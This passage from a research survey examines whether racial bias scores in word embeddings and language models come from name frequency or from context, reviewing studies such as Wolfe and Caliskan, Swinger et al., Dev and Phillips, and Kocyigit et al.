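The anti-Black score is the white names' difference minus the Black names' difference. It is 0.02 in the city with many Black residents and 0.08 in the other, although nobody in either city has written anything hostile. If rare words were at the negative end of the axis, as they can be in GloVe, the Black names would move to the unpleasant side. At a position of −0.5, for example, their difference would be −0.10 and the score would be 0.20.

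The regressions are consistent with this explanation but don't test each step. The unpleasant list includes rare words like "filth" and "vomit", but also common ones like "death" and "prison", so the two lists may not differ much in frequency.

The training method might also produce a similar result. Every local model starts from the shared one. If an area's tweets hardly ever mention "Latoya", the name's vector stays close to its position in the shared model, while it moves in areas where the name is more common. Scores would then depend on name frequency even if pleasant and unpleasant words were equally common.

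The study also doesn't explain the average level of the bias. Suppose a stereotype shared by the whole country adds 0.05 to the score everywhere. The two cities in the example would then score 0.07 and 0.13, and name frequency would still explain the whole difference between them. A regression across places can't detect the 0.05. Van Loon and colleagues used only CBOW, so their result doesn't show whether frequency produces GloVe's racial scores.

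Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, looked for a link between rarity and unpleasantness in four language models. They labelled 3,757 American first names by the racial group and sex that most often have each name. Then they counted the names in copies or reconstructions of the models' training text. These are the median counts in Wikipedia:

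| | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5,968 | 28,455 |
| Asian | 5,660 | 10,102 |
| Hispanic | 3,372 | 8,384 |
| Black | 1,566 | 21,857 |

Among the names of the three minority groups, rarer names were less pleasant in BERT, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. Van Loon and colleagues cite this in support of their explanation, but the result depends on the word lists and the model. The correlation of 0.49 comes from lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. With the shorter lists of eight words each, it was −0.02. In GPT-2 the correlation was about zero with both sets of lists. T5 showed a weak positive correlation (0.23) with the shorter lists only, and XLNet showed a weak negative correlation (−0.14) with the longer ones.

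Comparing Black men's names with white women's names could help separate the effects of race and rarity, which a test that pools men's and women's names can't do. The typical Black man's name is nearly four times as common in Wikipedia as the typical white woman's name. If rarity alone made names unpleasant, white women's names should score as less pleasant than Black men's names, and if race mattered more, the order should be reversed.

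Frequency had the opposite effect on gender stereotypes. In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more closely it was associated with family rather than career, with a correlation of −0.55. This would be expected if the stereotype came from the training text, because a common name gives a model more contexts to learn it from.

These models also represent rare names more crudely. BERT has a single token for 62% of white men's names but for only 8% of Black women's names, and it builds the rest from fragments. In all four models, a rare name's vector also changed less from one sentence to another. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) withdrew a separate result, about how much the models change a rare name's representation between layers, because of a bug in the code. The correlations with pleasantness don't depend on that result.

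### Associations that rarity can't easily explain

A frequency effect should pull names towards rare words in general. It would not obviously link a group of names to American football, or to one kind of crime rather than another. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, found many such specific associations without choosing the racial groups or the word lists in advance.

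The program sorts first names into 12 groups by the similarity of their vectors, and the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations. In each category, it picks the three words most strongly associated with each group of names. To rule out coincidences, it randomly rotates the name vectors relative to the word vectors 10,000 times, and keeps an association only if the rotated versions rarely produce one as strong.

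The names fell into recognizable social groups. In the Google News vectors, one group included "Miguel", "Deisy" and "Yareli", and on average 70% of the people with its names were Hispanic. Another group, which included "Dashaun", "Jamell" and "Demetrius", was 95% male and 32% Black. Its Black share was much higher than in the other mostly male groups, though most people with the group's names were white.

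The words for the "Dashaun" group included "cornerback" and "tailback" (positions in American football), "segregation" and "lynching", and "aggravated robbery". Those for the "Miguel" group included "tortillas", "undocumented" and "drug traffickers". Swinger and colleagues asked crowd workers which group of names society would stereotypically connect with each set of words. This is how often the workers' most common answer matched the program's:

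| Embedding | Significant associations | Matches with the workers' choice | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText, web pages | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe, web pages | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The workers chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would have matched far less often. The percentages cover all kinds of stereotypes, including those about gender, age and religion. The workers judged only the 12 strongest categories for each embedding.

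GloVe gives the most associations here too, but the workers recognized a smaller share of them. FastText and word2vec contain racial associations that people recognize, even though neither algorithm showed any in the name tests when trained on Wikipedia. The corpora here are much larger than Wikipedia, with about 100 billion words for word2vec and 600 billion for fastText, and the program searches for the strongest associations instead of testing a fixed list. A null result on pleasantness therefore doesn't mean an algorithm has learned no racial stereotypes.

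The program compares each crime word with the average for the crime category, so it shows only which crimes lie closest to a group of names. A group of names whose bearers were 95% white, including "Kaylei" and "Carsyn", got "vehicular homicide" and "child endangerment". Another mostly white group got "tax evasion". The differences resemble stereotypes about who commits which crime, but they don't show that the embedding connects Black names with crime in general more than it does white ones.

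Swinger and colleagues also tested whether deleting the names would remove the associations. In the Google News vectors, "hostess" lies closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", while "cab driver" lies closer to "cornerback". Of 2,713 such combinations, 99% went in the direction expected from the name associations. The figures for the other two embeddings were 98% and 97%. These comparisons use ordinary words instead of rare names, but many, including the "hostess" example, probably reflect gender at least as much as race.

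Dev and Phillips tried to reduce the problem of rarity by choosing Hispanic names that are common in Wikipedia. They trained GloVe on 4.57 billion words and compared how strongly the Hispanic names and European American names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect size was 1.46, compared with 1.80 for the African American names in the earlier tests. They also computed a direction from the average European American name to the average Hispanic name, much like a gender direction, and found "latino", "drugs" and "illegal" near the Hispanic end. Even the common Hispanic names may still be rarer than the European American ones, so frequency could explain part of the effect size, though it is a less plausible reason for "drugs" being near the Hispanic end.

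Removing this direction reduced the Hispanic score to 0.48, and the same treatment reduced the African American score from 1.80 to 0.43. The researchers computed each direction from half of the names and tested it on the other half, so the association doesn't come from just a few names. But this test doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a frequency effect, because the names in both halves are rare.

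Another way to check the frequency effect is to whiten the vectors, which should weaken it. When Ono and colleagues did this, 12 results lost their significance, eight of them racial. The first set of names no longer gave a significant effect in either GloVe or the word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The résumé names still gave significant but smaller effects in both. So part of the racial association seems to survive whitening, and it is the same part in both embeddings, although they were trained on different text.

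Results from news articles point the same way. On articles from liberal, neutral and conservative outlets, Spliethöver and colleagues got ethnicity scores between −0.06 and 0.10 with word2vec, and between 0.56 and 0.68 with the method that hides word frequency from the vectors. If the racial association came from frequency, hiding frequency should have lowered the score. But this comparison is as unreliable as the one for gender, because the word2vec vectors were so poor. The scores around 0.6 are more informative on their own, because the method that hides frequency started from random vectors, so it can't have picked up the association from any other text.

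### Counting words around real people

Counts in the text are the most direct evidence because they involve no learning algorithm. In *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias*, Kocyigit, Andy and Wijaya (2023) used the full names of real people instead of lists of typical first names. They took about 22,000 people with ties to the United States from Wikidata, a database related to Wikipedia, and found about 3,000 of them in a collection of five-word phrases from American books published between 1850 and 2000.

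For each decade, the researchers calculated what percentage of the words around Black and white figures appeared on a list of 3,360 offensive or derogatory words. They dropped a word from the list in decades when its meaning seemed to have been different. The percentage for Black figures was higher throughout. It fell after the Civil War, rose again from the 1900s to the 1950s, and then declined somewhat, but in the most recent decades it was still 50% higher than for white figures.

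This figure is a percentage of the words around each group, so mentioning Black people less often doesn't raise it. The books must therefore use different words around people of different races. Those words may describe what happened to people rather than what the author thought of them. An account of a civil rights leader's arrest contains harsh words even if the writer admires the leader. An embedding would learn the association in either case, much as GloVe learned from fair obituaries of male astronomers.

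Kocyigit and colleagues also trained one vector for each group in each decade, using 500,000-word samples for both so that neither group was rarer. They compared the two vectors along 732 scales between opposite sets of adjectives. In the 1860s, one of the two largest differences placed white figures nearer "superior" and Black figures nearer "subordinate". In the 1990s, one of the two largest placed white figures nearer "eminent" and Black figures nearer "inferior".

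Other results are less consistent. The largest difference in the 1940s placed Black figures nearer "renowned" and "celebrated", and the largest in the 1990s placed white figures nearer "unsuccessful". Some of the scales make no sense for people, such as one from "grainy" to "floury" in the 1870s. The word counts are better evidence than these vectors, because the training method is designed to favour words that are much more common around one group than the other, so a few unusual words can have a large influence.

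Group labels such as "African American" would avoid the need for names, but they have their own problems. In the books, such phrases matched only about 10,000 times per decade before 1970, roughly a hundredth as often as the personal names. "Black" and "white" are also colours. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), the words that occurred unusually often with "arab" were mostly proper nouns and related terms like "palestinian", which reflect geography rather than a stereotype. The researchers added a second score for whether a sentence portrays the group favourably or unfavourably. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), a thesis, uses both WEAT and PMI to study race, so a word such as "honourable" gets one score from the vectors and another from co-occurrence counts.

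### Experiments that researchers have run only for gender

For gender, researchers have measured associations in the text and the vectors on the same scale, removed the newspaper articles that contribute most to a gender score, and swapped the sex of people in half of a corpus. There seems to be no comparable set of experiments for race. Silva and colleagues estimated which sentences contribute to a racial score, but didn't retrain an embedding to check their estimates. Even the basic racial tests are difficult to repeat in other languages. Lauscher and Glavaš covered seven languages, but ran the racial tests only in English because the vocabularies of the other six lacked most of the names.

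Recent research on race has mostly moved to language models, where tracing an association to its source is even harder. In tests by Ono and colleagues, all three racial results in BERT stopped being significant after whitening, but all three remained significant in RoBERTa, a closely related model. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers inserted 200 names into 211 otherwise unchanged short biographies and collected about four million responses from language models.

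They started with the 1,000 most frequent first names in each group, which should avoid the rarest ones. They then kept the names whose vectors lay closest to phrases such as "Black American community" and furthest from those for other groups. This gives models a clear signal of the race associated with each name, but it may also favour names with unusually strong racial associations. The experiment shows how models respond to names but wasn't designed to find out where the responses come from.

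For fixed word embeddings, a fairly easy experiment could separate the effect of name frequency from that of context. A researcher could delete random sentences containing the European American names, as Valentini and colleagues did with "he", until those names were as rare as the African American ones, then retrain both GloVe and CBOW. If GloVe's racial score fell to zero, the score would have come from name frequency. If it stayed near 1.2, the difference would have to lie in the words around the names, which would leave the question of why CBOW's score doesn't reflect it.
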